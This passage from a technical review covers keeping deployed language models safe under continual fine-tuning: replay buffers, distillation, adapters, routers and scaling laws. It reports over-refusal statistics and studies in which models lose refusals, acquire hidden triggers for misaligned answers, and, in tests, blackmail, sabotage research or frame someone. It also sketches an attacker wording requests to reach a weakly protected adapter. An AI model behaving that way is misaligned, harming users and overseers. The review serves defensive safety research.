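| No replay | 69.6 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| ER (written answers) | 1.0 | 66.4 | 28.0 |
| DER (distillation) | 46.7 | 18.1 | 7.9 |
| DER++ (both) | 7.1 | 60.5 | 17.3 |
| Llama before training | 5.8 | 72.4 | 4.8 |
| No replay | 38.3 | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| ER (written answers) | 1.2 | 77.2 | 24.9 |
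| DER (distillation) | 4.9 | 74.9 | 4.5 |
| DER++ (both) | 1.4 | 72.3 | 10.5 |

Written refusals made Mistral far safer than it had ever been, but it then refused two thirds of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard. Distillation kept both its safety and its refusal rate on harmless requests close to where they started. A control run with the same batches and number of steps but without the replay losses ended within 3.4 points of ordinary training on every measure, so the replay losses caused the differences.

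Distillation preserves the reference model's faults because its loss is zero when the model matches the reference. Mistral already refused every harmful request in the buffer, so distillation had nothing to correct there. Distillation also kept behaviour on other requests close to that of the original model, which fulfilled about half of the dangerous ones. On Llama, it preserved both a low ASR and an over-refusal rate above 70%. The same explanation fits DER's much lower ASR in *Unforgotten Safety*, where the teacher had just completed safety training. A developer should therefore correct a reference model's faults before distilling from it.

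The effects of the two terms are not additive. Written refusals lowered Mistral's ASR by 68.6 points alone and by 39.6 points when added to distillation. On Llama, DER++ was a good compromise, with nearly the same ASR as ER and less than half the over-refusal on XSTest. With DER++, task order also had little effect on final ASR, which stayed between 6.2% and 8.8% on Mistral and between 0.8% and 2.1% on Llama across all six orders.

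A developer looking only at task scores would not have noticed the refusals, because Mistral's average code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 under every method. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not vary the coefficients α and β, so the large weight their averaging gave to stored examples could have caused some of ER's over-refusal.

### Harmless examples in the buffer

Adding harmless examples reduced over-refusal, but the updated model still refused almost four times as often as the original. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated two of the DER++ runs on Mistral with 250 harmful and 250 harmless examples. Over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard fell from 58.8% to 48.0% in one run and from 64.6% to 50.0% in the other, while ASR rose from 8.3% to 13.8% and from 6.7% to 7.9%, respectively.

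Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that mixing in a few hundred safety examples, 3% of the training data, made models substantially safer. But with too many safety examples, the models began to refuse safe questions, such as how to kill weeds, that superficially resembled unsafe ones.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace the problem to the harmless parts of harmful requests. One of their training examples is a request for instructions on breaking into a locked filing cabinet and stealing documents from an office. The harmless version is a request for instructions on opening a filing cabinet and retrieving documents legally. A Llama-3 model whose refusals had been removed turned down 3.6% of such harmless versions. After training only on refusals of the harmful versions, it turned down all the harmless ones.

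Ordinary helpful examples did little to reduce over-refusal. When Xue and colleagues added about 22,000 Alpaca instructions to the refusals, the model still refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems. With just 248 harmless examples built from the harmful requests, it refused 1.0% of them. Over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard fell from 99.9% to 59.2%, while the attack success rate on one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

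These models were learning to refuse from scratch, so the effect may be smaller when replay only has to maintain existing refusals. But the effect could explain why the harmless examples helped Mistral so little. They were elaborately worded requests from the same collection, while the harmful ones were plain. The model could therefore have learned to tell them apart by style. For each harmful request in the buffer, a developer could store a harmless counterpart with the same wording and setting.

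### The refusal direction

A developer might try to monitor safety by examining the model's activations. Earlier research found that refusal in many models depends on a single direction in the activations. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado computed this direction the same way as a persona vector, by comparing average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They then measured how far training had rotated it by taking the cosine between the new direction and the original, where 1 means no rotation.

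| Training of Mistral | Cosine with original direction | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.74 | 69.6 |
| ER | 0.72 | 1.0 |
| DER | 0.98 | 46.7 |
| DER++ | 0.96 | 7.1 |

Rotation of the refusal direction shows that something about refusal has changed, but not whether the model now refuses more or less. Ordinary training and ER rotated the direction by almost the same amount, yet one produced the least safe model and the other the safest. DER and DER++ both preserved the direction, but their ASRs differed by almost 40 points.

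Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also removed each model's own refusal direction from its activations while it answered 60 harmful prompts. On Llama, this eliminated 71% of refusals after DER but only 6% after ER. Training on replayed refusals may have taught Llama to refuse through a different mechanism, or the direction could have moved to a layer the researchers did not examine. Either way, a developer who tracked only the original direction would have misjudged the ER model, so tracking it can't replace testing the model's answers.

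### Buffer size and replay frequency

A buffer of old examples can be small if the model sees them often. Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *SuRe*, trained T5 on 15 text-classification tasks in sequence and varied the buffer's size and how often the model saw old examples. With one old example for every four new ones, increasing the buffer from 150 to 1,500 randomly chosen examples raised final accuracy from 71.5% to 73.0%. With 300 stored examples, accuracy was 73.4% when the model saw one old example for every two new ones and 66.6% when it saw one for every sixteen.

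In the few results on safety, buffer size matters little. In *Unforgotten Safety*, cutting DER's buffer from 250 examples to 50 raised the attack success rate only from 2.3% to 3.5% when 10% of the data was harmful. Larger buffers do not always help with ordinary tasks either. In *CL²GEC* (2025), a benchmark for correcting Chinese grammar, most scores peaked when the buffer held 2% or 5% of the data rather than 10%.

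Hazard and colleagues gained another 0.7 to 1.7 points, depending on replay frequency, by storing the examples with the highest loss. This is risky with unfiltered traffic, where a high loss may mean an answer is wrong. Their method also requires knowing when one task ends and the next begins. Buzzega and colleagues used reservoir sampling, which works on a continuous stream. It fills the buffer with the first N examples, then admits the nth example with probability N/n, replacing a random stored one. Every example seen so far therefore has the same chance of being in the buffer.

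Reservoir sampling gives every conversation an equal chance of being kept, so it keeps too few examples of rare behaviours. If one conversation in a thousand contains a refusal, a reservoir of 500 conversations will hold an average of 0.5 conversations with refusals. Safety examples therefore need a separate buffer that user traffic cannot displace.

Replaying old examples more often can reduce both accuracy on new tasks and the share of harmless requests a model answers. Shihab, Afrin and Sharma (2026), in *Dynamic Proxy-Mixing*, taught Llama-3-8B safety, then code, creative writing and mathematics. With 10% replay spread randomly over the earlier tasks, the final model refused 58.7% of harmful requests and answered 89.1% of harmless ones. With 30%, it refused 67.3% and answered 86.4%. Over five task sequences, accuracy on newly learned tasks was 72.4% without replay, 69.8% with 10% and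 67.0% with 30%.

Adjusting the share during training did better than either fixed share. With a simple rule that replays each task in proportion to the recent rise in its validation loss, the model refused 73.5% of harmful requests and answered 87.0% of harmless ones. Shihab and colleagues also trained a controller on a small model by reinforcement learning, then used it unchanged on Llama. The controller chose a new mixture every 50 steps, and Llama refused 81.2% of harmful requests and answered 88.3% of harmless ones. The simple rule is a sensible place to start because it needs only a small validation set for each behaviour.

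Replaying a fixed share of old examples also protects against forgetting unevenly. In continued pretraining experiments in *Replay on Demand* (2026), it reduced forgetting overall, but the kinds of text that models forgot most without replay generally remained the most forgotten. A small share is sometimes too little. In one stress test in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a reasoning model lost 72.9 points without replay and still lost 39.6 with it.

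### Which safety examples to store

Storing examples that resemble the safety tests a model has to pass can improve its test score without making it behave better elsewhere, as Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time.

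Training on about 10,000 scenarios like the test, in which the assistant behaved well, lowered the misbehaviour rate only to 15%. When the assistant's answers also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Three million tokens of these matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better in the audit. The result depended on the quality of the answers. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%.

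This was safety training, not replay during an update, and it did not measure ordinary refusals. Still, it suggests storing answers that explain their reasons instead of hundreds of copies of a stock apology. It also suggests keeping the buffer different from the release tests, because if the two are similar, a good score may show only that the model has memorized its stored examples. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as one particular jailbreak.

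The format of the examples matters too. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues think this largely caused its misbehaviour as an agent. Adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the harmful requests made later models improve faster, even though the tools were useless for those requests. A developer whose users run agents should also store safety examples that include tool descriptions and varied system prompts.

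### Storing users' conversations

A safety buffer can be built from public data instead of users' conversations. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado took their examples from WildJailbreak, a public dataset, and *Unforgotten Safety* uses the same source. Ordinary skills are harder to cover this way, because the best record of what users ask for is their past requests. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that access to old data raises privacy, governance and licensing problems that their method does not address. Replay makes the privacy problem worse, because a model trained on the same conversation in repeated updates is more likely to memorize it.

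Deletion is also difficult. If a user withdraws a conversation, the developer can remove it and its logits from the buffer, but this doesn't undo its effect on the weights. A developer who starts each round from the reference model can leave the conversation out of the next round. A developer who trains each checkpoint from the previous one has no equally simple remedy, and needs at least a record of which conversations went into which update. An updated checkpoint used as the teacher could also pass on what it learned from the deleted conversation. A reference model that has never trained on user traffic avoids this.

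Another option is to have the model write the old examples instead of storing them. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) tested this on a tiny model that learned addition, reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn, and self-generated replay eliminated the forgetting. In more realistic tests, matching the earlier model's probabilities with a KL penalty led to the least forgetting, and training on the replay text as ordinary data was only slightly worse. The developer would still have to supply harmful prompts to preserve safety behavior, because a model writing freely will rarely produce a refusal. Generating the text with the reference model is also safer, since a model trained on users' conversations might reproduce parts of them.

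## Sending different tasks to different parameters

Task-aware gating gives different tasks different parameters, whereas regularization and replay keep every task in the same weights and try to limit interference. In the simplest version, the developer freezes the original model and trains one LoRA adapter for each known task, such as coding, translation or medical questions. Each request runs with the adapter for its task. An update to the translation adapter can't affect answers about code, as long as code requests never use that adapter. The separation also blocks transfer between tasks, so better translation data improves only translation.

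The approach is older than adapters. Progressive networks, from 2016, added a new network for each task, which could use the internal features of the earlier ones. Freezing the earlier networks prevented forgetting, but the model grew with every task. PackNet kept the size fixed and used masks to select the weights for each task. After each task, it pruned the least important weights, froze the rest and retrained the pruned weights on the next task. Hard Attention to the Task learned masks over a network's units during training. All three methods need a task label for every input, which user traffic doesn't have.

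### How a gate combines adapters

Without labels, a router has to work out from the request which adapters to use. It gives each adapter a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and the layer computes

output = W h + Σ g_i(x) A_i B_i h

where h is the layer's input, W is the original weight matrix, A_i B_i is adapter i and g_i(x) is its gate for request x.

Suppose a layer has two outputs. The original weights give (2, 1), the coding adapter adds (1, 0) and the medical adapter adds (−1, 2). These values normally differ between requests, but the table keeps them the same to show the effect of the gates.

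| Request | Coding gate | Medical gate | Layer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a sorting function | 0.95 | 0.05 | (2.9, 1.1) |
| Write code that calculates a child's dose of paracetamol | 0.5 | 0.5 | (2.0, 2.0) |
| Either request, with no router | 1 | 1 | (2.0, 3.0) |

The sorting request gets almost the same output as it would with the coding adapter alone, (3, 1). On the dosing request, the two adapters' contributions to the first output cancel, so the coding adapter's effect there is lost. Sending the request to one adapter would avoid this but lose the other skill. Neither adapter has trained on such requests, so a blend of them may not work. O-LoRA in effect sets every gate to 1, so even though its adapters are perpendicular, each one alters the output for every request.

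### GainLoRA and gates that forget

*Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Language Models* (Liang and Li, 2025) introduces GainLoRA, which trains a gate along with each new adapter. The gate is a small network that takes as input the average of the request's token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input. It is trained only on the new task, where opening the gate lowers the loss, so it could easily learn to open for everything. To prevent this, GainLoRA starts the gate at zero for inputs from earlier tasks and projects every update to the gate away from the directions those inputs occupy. This requires storing the directions but no old examples.

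The main test had 15 tasks in sequence, three each of dialogue generation, information extraction, question answering, summarization and sentiment analysis. On Llama-2-13B, adding gates to O-LoRA raised the average final score from 43.9 to 52.5 and cut forgetting from 14.2 points to 4.8.

With O-LoRA, the gates reduced forgetting only when they were themselves protected from it, and unprotected gates were worse than none. On T5-large, forgetting was 2.3 points with protected gates, 30.3 when Liang and Li removed the projection that protects them, and 19.2 without gates. On Llama-2-7B, it was 5.0 points with protected gates, 23.1 with unprotected gates and 15.8 without gates. Unprotected gates did less harm with another method of training the adapters, and on Llama-2-7B they were still better than no gates.

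### Routers that need no training

*Latent-LoRA* (Rahimi Azghan, Gudur and colleagues, 2026) also averages each request's token embeddings, but it fits a set of bell curves to each task's averages instead of training a router by gradient descent. The router calculates how probable a new request is under each task's curves, rescales the results to add up to one, and uses them as the gates. Gradient updates therefore can't corrupt the router, though a new task can still take some probability from an old one.

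On the same 15 tasks with Llama-2-13B, Latent-LoRA lost 0.01 points to forgetting and finished with a score of 56.2, while GainLoRA lost 2.0 points and finished with 54.9. Latent-LoRA also uses a different kind of adapter, so the router may not explain the whole gain. Rahimi Azghan and colleagues acknowledge that the router may not separate tasks with similar inputs. It also discards word order because it averages the embeddings. Harmful and harmless requests about code share most of their vocabulary, so the router would be poor at sending the harmful ones to a special safety adapter.

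A system that encounters new tasks needs a rule for when to create an adapter. In *CaLLM* (Celik, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren, 2026), the router averages the original model's final-layer activations over a batch of requests and compares the result with a stored average, or prototype, for each adapter. If the nearest prototype is close enough, the batch trains that adapter. Otherwise the system creates a new adapter or, if it has reached its adapter limit, overwrites the least-used one.

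Celik and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B on eight varied tasks in sequence, including code, arithmetic and German text. The final average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.41 with CaLLM, 0.16 with a single adapter and 0.29 with no training. TreeLoRA, which organizes adapters by the similarity of their gradients, reached 0.39 and did much better than CaLLM at arithmetic. Separate adapters stop tasks from damaging one another, but a bad update can still make the model worse at the task it was trained on. On a Chinese task about identifying a writer's stance, CaLLM scored 0.43, below the untrained model's 0.62.

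With four adapters for eight tasks, sequential training lowered scores on earlier tasks by an average of 0.19. When the tasks were interleaved, four adapters gave a slightly higher running score than eight (0.42 against 0.39), probably because the stream kept training each shared adapter on all of its tasks. The results come from one run each, but they suggest that a developer with mixed traffic may need only a few broad adapters.

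Each batch in that stream contained a single task. A batch of real traffic would mix tasks, and its average could fall between all the prototypes, so the developer would have to route requests individually before grouping them for training. Overwriting the least-used adapter is also risky because it removes rare abilities, which are already the least likely to survive training on mixed traffic. Celik and colleagues found that the router avoided such losses by grouping similar tasks, but they tested it on streams of only 8 and 19 tasks.

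### Mixture-of-experts layers and memory slots

Many large language models already contain routers. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer, a router sends each token to a few of many parallel subnetworks, called experts. This saves computation because most experts are idle for any given token, but it does not isolate tasks. One request can use many experts, and all requests share the attention layers. *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* (2026) identifies those shared layers as one reason such models still forget.

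A memory layer takes the division much further. In the version that Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used, it holds a million slots, and each token looks up 32 of them in each of four parallel lookups. Training every slot that a batch uses still causes forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore train only the slots with the highest scores:

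score(i) = [c(i) / Σ c(j)] · log[(N + 1) / (b(i) + 1)]

Here c(i) is the number of times the batch looks up slot i, N is the number of background batches of ordinary pretraining text, and b(i) is the number of those that use the slot. Suppose a batch makes 10,000 lookups and N is 1,000. A slot with 50 lookups that also appears in 999 background batches scores 0.000005. A slot with 10 lookups that appears in only nine background batches scores 0.0046, so it is much more likely to be trained.

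Lin and colleagues taught 1.3-billion-parameter models 1,000 facts, one at a time. Scores on other factual questions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. All three methods learned the new facts equally well. The sparse runs used a different optimizer, but the advantage remained when all methods used the same one. Sparse memory fine-tuning suits mixed traffic because it chooses which memory slots to update for each batch and needs no task boundaries.

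Most deployed models have no memory layers. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced three layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B with memory layers, then retrained the model on general conversations to repair the damage from the replacement. Sparse updates again preserved other abilities better than full fine-tuning. A slot score based on KL divergence helped on one dataset but caused slightly more forgetting on another.

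These experiments tested facts and reasoning. The method could damage refusals, depending on the choice of background text. Pretraining text contains few refusals, so the slots that support them would appear to be rarely used. If the traffic included a fulfilled harmful request, those slots could be among the first to change. A developer could prevent this by freezing every slot that the model uses heavily on stored refusals.

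### Conversations that change task

A user may ask about a Python error in one message and a medicine in the next. A router that chooses once per conversation would send the second question to the coding adapter. Mind Lab's *Macaron-V1* (2026) instead chooses one of four adapters (chat, agent work, coding or interface design) for each user message. The chat adapter makes this choice by reading the message and outputting one of four permitted labels. The chosen adapter also handles the results of any tools it calls. Mind Lab did not compare this design with a single adapter trained on the same budget, so it is unknown how much interference the design prevents.

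To save time, a language model stores intermediate results for the conversation so far in a key-value (KV) cache. Changing adapters causes a problem because results computed with one adapter do not match what another would have produced, and recomputing them takes longer as the conversation grows. *Macaron-V1* gives each adapter its own view of the conversation, plus summaries of up to 192 tokens from the others. This could weaken safety. If a user describes a plan to hurt someone while using the chat adapter and then asks the coding adapter for a tracking program, the plan is in the coding adapter's context only if the summary mentions it.

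Another solution is to train the adapter to work from the original model's cache. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) does this for an adapter that switches on for reasoning problems, with no loss of reasoning accuracy. The same mismatch occurs when a developer releases an updated adapter during a conversation. *LiveLoRA* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) freezes all but the model's last block, which makes the cache exactly convertible but lets the update change much less of the model. With 32 conversations of 8,000 tokens each, converting the cache was on average 69 times faster than recomputing it.

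Ordinary logs are also poor training data for a per-message router. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) points out that most conversation datasets record only one model's replies, so they do not show whether another model would have answered better.

### Routes that change during training

Fine-tuning can make an MoE model forget by sending old inputs to different experts, which *SAME* (2026) calls router drift, or by changing the experts those inputs still go to, which it calls expert drift. *On Token's Dilemma* (2026) traces router drift in image-and-text models to tokens in the new data that are ambiguous or resemble those from old tasks. Training on these tokens teaches the model little but changes how the router handles old inputs. User traffic is full of such tokens, because a medical question and a coding question share most of their ordinary words.

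A router can drift quickly. During reinforcement learning on MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the share of experts in one layer that received less than a tenth of the average load rose from 0.5% to 22% in 20 steps. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that restoring the router's original weights almost restored the balance and left benchmark scores unchanged. The developers then froze the router, which fixed the load problem. But a frozen router can still send a request to different experts if training changes the activations it receives. If this happened only to rare harmful requests, average loads would not reveal it.

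Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, used KL divergence to compare the router's probabilities for harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. Even training on Alpaca changed the routes of these requests, and models gave more unsafe answers as the routes moved further.

Their defence, SafeMoE, adds occasional training steps that penalize this divergence on 100 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers after training on 5,000 dialogue summaries and 500 harmful examples.

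| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Safety examples added | SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0 | 62 | 46 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 | 49 | 11 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0 | 70 | 25 | 1 |

SafeMoE lowered summary scores by at most one point. The results suggest that keeping the routes stable protects safety, but they do not prove that routing alone caused the loss of safety. Each layer's router takes activations from the layers below as input, so keeping its choices stable also limits how much those activations can change. The scores do not measure over-refusal.

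### Keeping every route safe

Users can influence which adapter handles a request by how they word it. Suppose the coding adapter has an attack success rate (ASR) of 30% and the others have 2%. If one test request in ten goes to the coding adapter, the average ASR is 4.8%. But an attacker who phrases every request as a programming problem would succeed 30% of the time, so the safety of a routed model depends on its weakest adapter.

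Developers can protect every route by including safety examples in each adapter's training. The examples can resemble that adapter's own requests, but each adapter may develop its own pattern of over-refusal, and a rarely updated one may not receive later corrections. Alternatively, all the routes can share one safety component. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) treats safety as another domain and trains a separate adapter for it. A developer could keep that adapter active for every request, so that one correction would reach all the routes.

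A task adapter can cancel a shared component's effect on refusals even when the shared component is frozen. For example, if the shared component adds 2 to the score for refusing and the coding adapter subtracts 3, the model is less likely to refuse than it would be with neither. Each task adapter therefore also needs a constraint that prevents this.

The available comparisons favour shared protection. In the SafeAnchor experiments, Guo, Wu and Yiu preserved much more safety by protecting shared directions than by mixing safety examples into each domain. SafeMoE also did much better than adding safety examples. Both methods used safety examples too, but to preserve the reference model's behaviour, as distillation does, instead of only giving the model more refusals to imitate. Neither experiment tested a set of adapters with a router, but a developer could apply the same approach there by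 training each adapter with the shared safety adapter switched on and penalizing departures from the reference model's outputs on stored harmful and harmless requests.

### Failures that appear only in context

A general safety test can miss a bad adapter because the router never selects it. If the coding adapter has learned to misbehave, questions about history or relationships will not reveal it. These tests can also miss misbehavior in a model without a router. GPT-4o models trained partly on insecure code passed general tests but misbehaved when the prompt resembled code. Dubiński and colleagues found a higher rate of misbehavior in GPT-4.1, at 31.2% when 20% of the training data was insecure code.

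Legitimate requests can create such a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on conversations in which users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. The trained model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when the same questions came with a note about preparing class materials, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%. A content filter would probably keep these conversations, because the users asked for the flawed code and explained that it was for teaching.

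Developers sometimes try to limit the effect of bad training examples by adding a system prompt that explains the behaviour, a method called inoculation prompting. The prompt can become another trigger for misaligned behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on obviously wrong trivia answers with such a prompt. When they used the prompt again in testing, about 12% of answers were misaligned if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers, and about 22% if another model had. Training on the model's own answers reduced this misalignment in some models but not in Qwen3-32B.

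Explicit gates make these failures easier to find. A developer can force the coding adapter on and run the entire safety test through it, whereas finding a trigger hidden in shared weights means guessing which prompts might activate it. If the router blends adapters, the developer has to test combinations too. Ten adapters form 45 pairs, and each pair can be blended in many proportions.

### An adapter for each user

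With per-user adapters, the account identifies the adapter, so there is no router that could degrade or pick the wrong one. One user's data cannot change another user's answers. But each adapter is in effect a separate model, and self-distillation can noticeably change a model's style within 50 interactions. Testing a million adapters on 200 harmful requests each would require 200 million answers. An update to the original model could change how all the adapters behave, so the developer would have to repeat the tests.

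Much of what these adapters learn is common to many users. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) looked for output directions that many users' adapters shared. They found that 32 directions, 0.8% of the total, accounted for 54 to 68% of the squared size of the updates in other users' adapters. They therefore built LINEUP, which trains shared components on many users and then fits only eight numbers for each new user. The user's history and current request also determine which shared components are active.

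Each private adapter in the comparison had 4.19 million numbers. At two bytes per number, storing private adapters for a million users would take about 8.4 terabytes, while storing LINEUP's eight-number codes would take 16 megabytes. LINEUP also scored better on all 12 measures across six personalization tasks, such as predicting a user's product ratings. None of the 12 covered refusals, but a developer could limit the range of the eight numbers and test that range far more thoroughly than millions of independent weights. However, data from the users who train the shared components can again affect everyone else.

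A developer who keeps private adapters will have to test a sample. If 3,000 randomly chosen adapters all pass, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of all adapters would fail the same test. With a million users, about 1,000 adapters could still be unsafe. A random sample could easily miss the few users who persistently reward harmful answers, so the developer should also test the adapters whose responses to harmful requests have the highest KL divergence from the reference model's.

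## Which mitigations hold up at the size of deployed models

Most published tests of these methods used models with at most 14 billion parameters and only a few updates. Cursor's Composer 2 has about a trillion parameters, and a five-hour cycle produces about 34 updates a week. A deployed model may have more parameters than the models tested, go through more successive updates, learn a wider variety of tasks, or train on more data in each update. The table covers model size and the number of updates. The largest model and the longest sequence of updates often come from different experiments.

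| Method | Largest model (parameters) | Longest sequence of tasks | Tests of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored safety examples (ER, DER, DER++) | 8 billion | 3 | yes |
| SafeAnchor | 7 billion | 5 | yes, but not over-refusal |
| Dynamic Proxy-Mixing | 8 billion | 5 | yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 billion | 7 | yes, after single tasks |
| Gated adapters (GainLoRA, Latent-LoRA) | 13 billion | 15 | no |
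| Replay of pretraining text | 6 billion | 5 | no |

The experiments also included few kinds of tasks and used little data. GainLoRA's 15 tasks covered five kinds of work, each with a clear start and end. The tests of ER and DER used 5,000 to 10,000 examples per task, while Cursor collects billions of tokens for each update.

### Scaling laws for forgetting

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how a result changes with model size or the amount of data. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fitted such laws to 1,500 runs. They fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, such as code and emails, and mixed in up to 5% of pretraining text. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining text:

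loss after = loss before + A · D^β / [(1 + B·p) · N]^α + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, and p is the share of pretraining text in the mixture. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text.

For code, A is 85, B is 1,512, α is 0.61, β is 0.33 and E is 0.05. With 30 million tokens of code and no pretraining text, the middle term is about 0.57 for the smallest model and 0.07 for the largest. Mixing in 1% pretraining text lowers the term for the largest model to about 0.013, as would making that model 16 times as large.

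Training on more data increases forgetting. Ten times as much code roughly doubles the middle term, and the model would have to be about 3.5 times as large to cancel that increase. Moving to a larger model may therefore not reduce forgetting if the developer also trains on far more traffic.

The law predicts well within the range tested. When Bethune and colleagues fitted it only to models of up to 334 million parameters, it predicted the larger models' loss with an average error of 0.83%. But that percentage is of the whole loss, so if the loss is about 3, the error is 0.025, which is more than a third of the largest model's predicted forgetting on code. A 70-billion-parameter model is also 55 times larger than any in the study.

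The law is about predicting text, so it does not show that 1% replay would preserve refusals, which are rare in pretraining text. If the elasticity argument is right and models tend to return to pretrained behaviour, replaying more of that text could weaken refusals further.

Parameter count is an incomplete measure of capacity. Bethune and colleagues pretrained every model on 100 tokens per parameter, but developers train some small models on up to 60,000 per parameter. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, a 6-million-parameter model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could not get better at Spanish without getting worse at English. Among models with equal pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less, but replay reduced forgetting more than size did.

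### Replay with larger models and more data

Larger changes seem to need more replay. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025) trained models with 99 million to 6 billion parameters on English, French and German in turn, using 100 billion tokens of each language. Filling 25% of each batch with old text was a better use of computation than enlarging the model, but raising the share from 25% to 50% was not.

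The same study also tested Reptile, which pulls the weights back towards an earlier version every 500 batches, keeping only a tenth of the change since the last pull. This favours weights for which the gradients of different batches have a positive dot product, and it adds almost no computation. With five languages instead of three, most methods led to more forgetting, but a 1-billion-parameter model trained with 50% replay and Reptile ended up slightly better at the earlier languages.

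A company that builds on another developer's open model usually lacks the original pretraining text, and replaying a substitute can make forgetting worse. *Forgetting in Language Models* tested this by teaching Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a hardware design language while replaying text from a different model's training set. Training on that text as ordinary data caused more forgetting than no replay. Using the same text only to keep the model's output probabilities close to the original model's almost eliminated the forgetting, and so did using text the model had written itself.

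### Do larger models keep their refusals?

Results from realistic training runs give little reason to rely on model size to prevent forgetting. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 30 models with the versions they were trained from. It counted the questions each model answered correctly before the additional training and incorrectly afterward, with a correction for guessing. Larger models forgot somewhat less after instruction tuning or further pretraining on a specialist subject. After heavy training on reasoning, no single factor explained how much a model forgot.

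Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, trained seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal and medical data and found no consistent link between size and forgetting. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro but 16.4% lower on tests in other languages. DPO on legal data reduced refusal of unsafe requests by 7.1% in Llama models and 1.1% in Qwen models. Model family mattered more than size, which again had no clear effect.

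The evidence on alignment is contradictory. Larger models lost safety faster in Ji and colleagues' experiments but had wider safety basins in Peng and colleagues'. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on narrow sets of bad data, such as insecure code. Only two consistently became broadly misaligned, but those cases were concentrated among the largest models, which adds a reason for concern.

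These results could all be true. Spare capacity helps a model store new facts without overwriting old ones, but learning to stop refusing a request takes very little capacity. A larger model may also learn more from each example, including bad ones. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, so a developer should assume that a large model needs as much protection as a small one.

### Dynamic Proxy-Mixing

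Tuning a replay schedule on a very large model is expensive, because each attempt requires a full training run. Dynamic Proxy-Mixing, the method from Shihab, Afrin and Sharma, learns the schedule on a small model instead:

1. Train a small model, normally Pythia with 410 million parameters, through the whole sequence of tasks.
2. Every 50 steps, measure its loss on validation examples from the current task and each earlier one. Subtract each task's running average and divide by its standard deviation.
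3. Feed these numbers and their recent changes to a controller, a small neural network that sets each task's share of the next batches.
4. Reward the controller for the result, and update it by reinforcement learning after each full run. Repeat for 200 runs.
5. Freeze the controller and use it to choose the mixture for the large model, based on the large model's own losses.

The reward in step 4 is

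reward = fall in current task's loss − λ · (average rise in earlier tasks' losses) + β · S

where S is a safety score and λ and β set the weights. Step 2 lets the controller work on models with different losses. Suppose the safety loss rises from 2.0 to 2.4 on the small model, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and from 1.0 to 1.2 on the large one, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the running averages stay the same, the controller receives a rise of 2 in both cases.

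The method works only if small and large models forget the same tasks. Shihab and colleagues ranked tasks by how much each model forgot them, and found a correlation of 0.90 between the rankings for the 410-million-parameter and 6.9-billion-parameter models. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because each sequence had only three to five tasks.

The table gives averages for Llama-3-8B over five sequences. InsCL is an existing method that chooses replay examples by the similarity of their instructions. Cost includes policy learning and the final run, as a multiple of one ordinary training run.

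| Replay method | Accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 32.6 | not given |
| 10%, chosen at random | 57.6 | 20.0 | 1 |
| InsCL | 63.5 | 12.1 | not given |
| Dynamic Proxy-Mixing | 66.9 | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| Controller trained on Llama itself | 68.1 | 7.1 | 121 |

The same controller also beat random replay by about eight points of accuracy on both Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. A developer with several models could therefore train one controller and reuse it across them.

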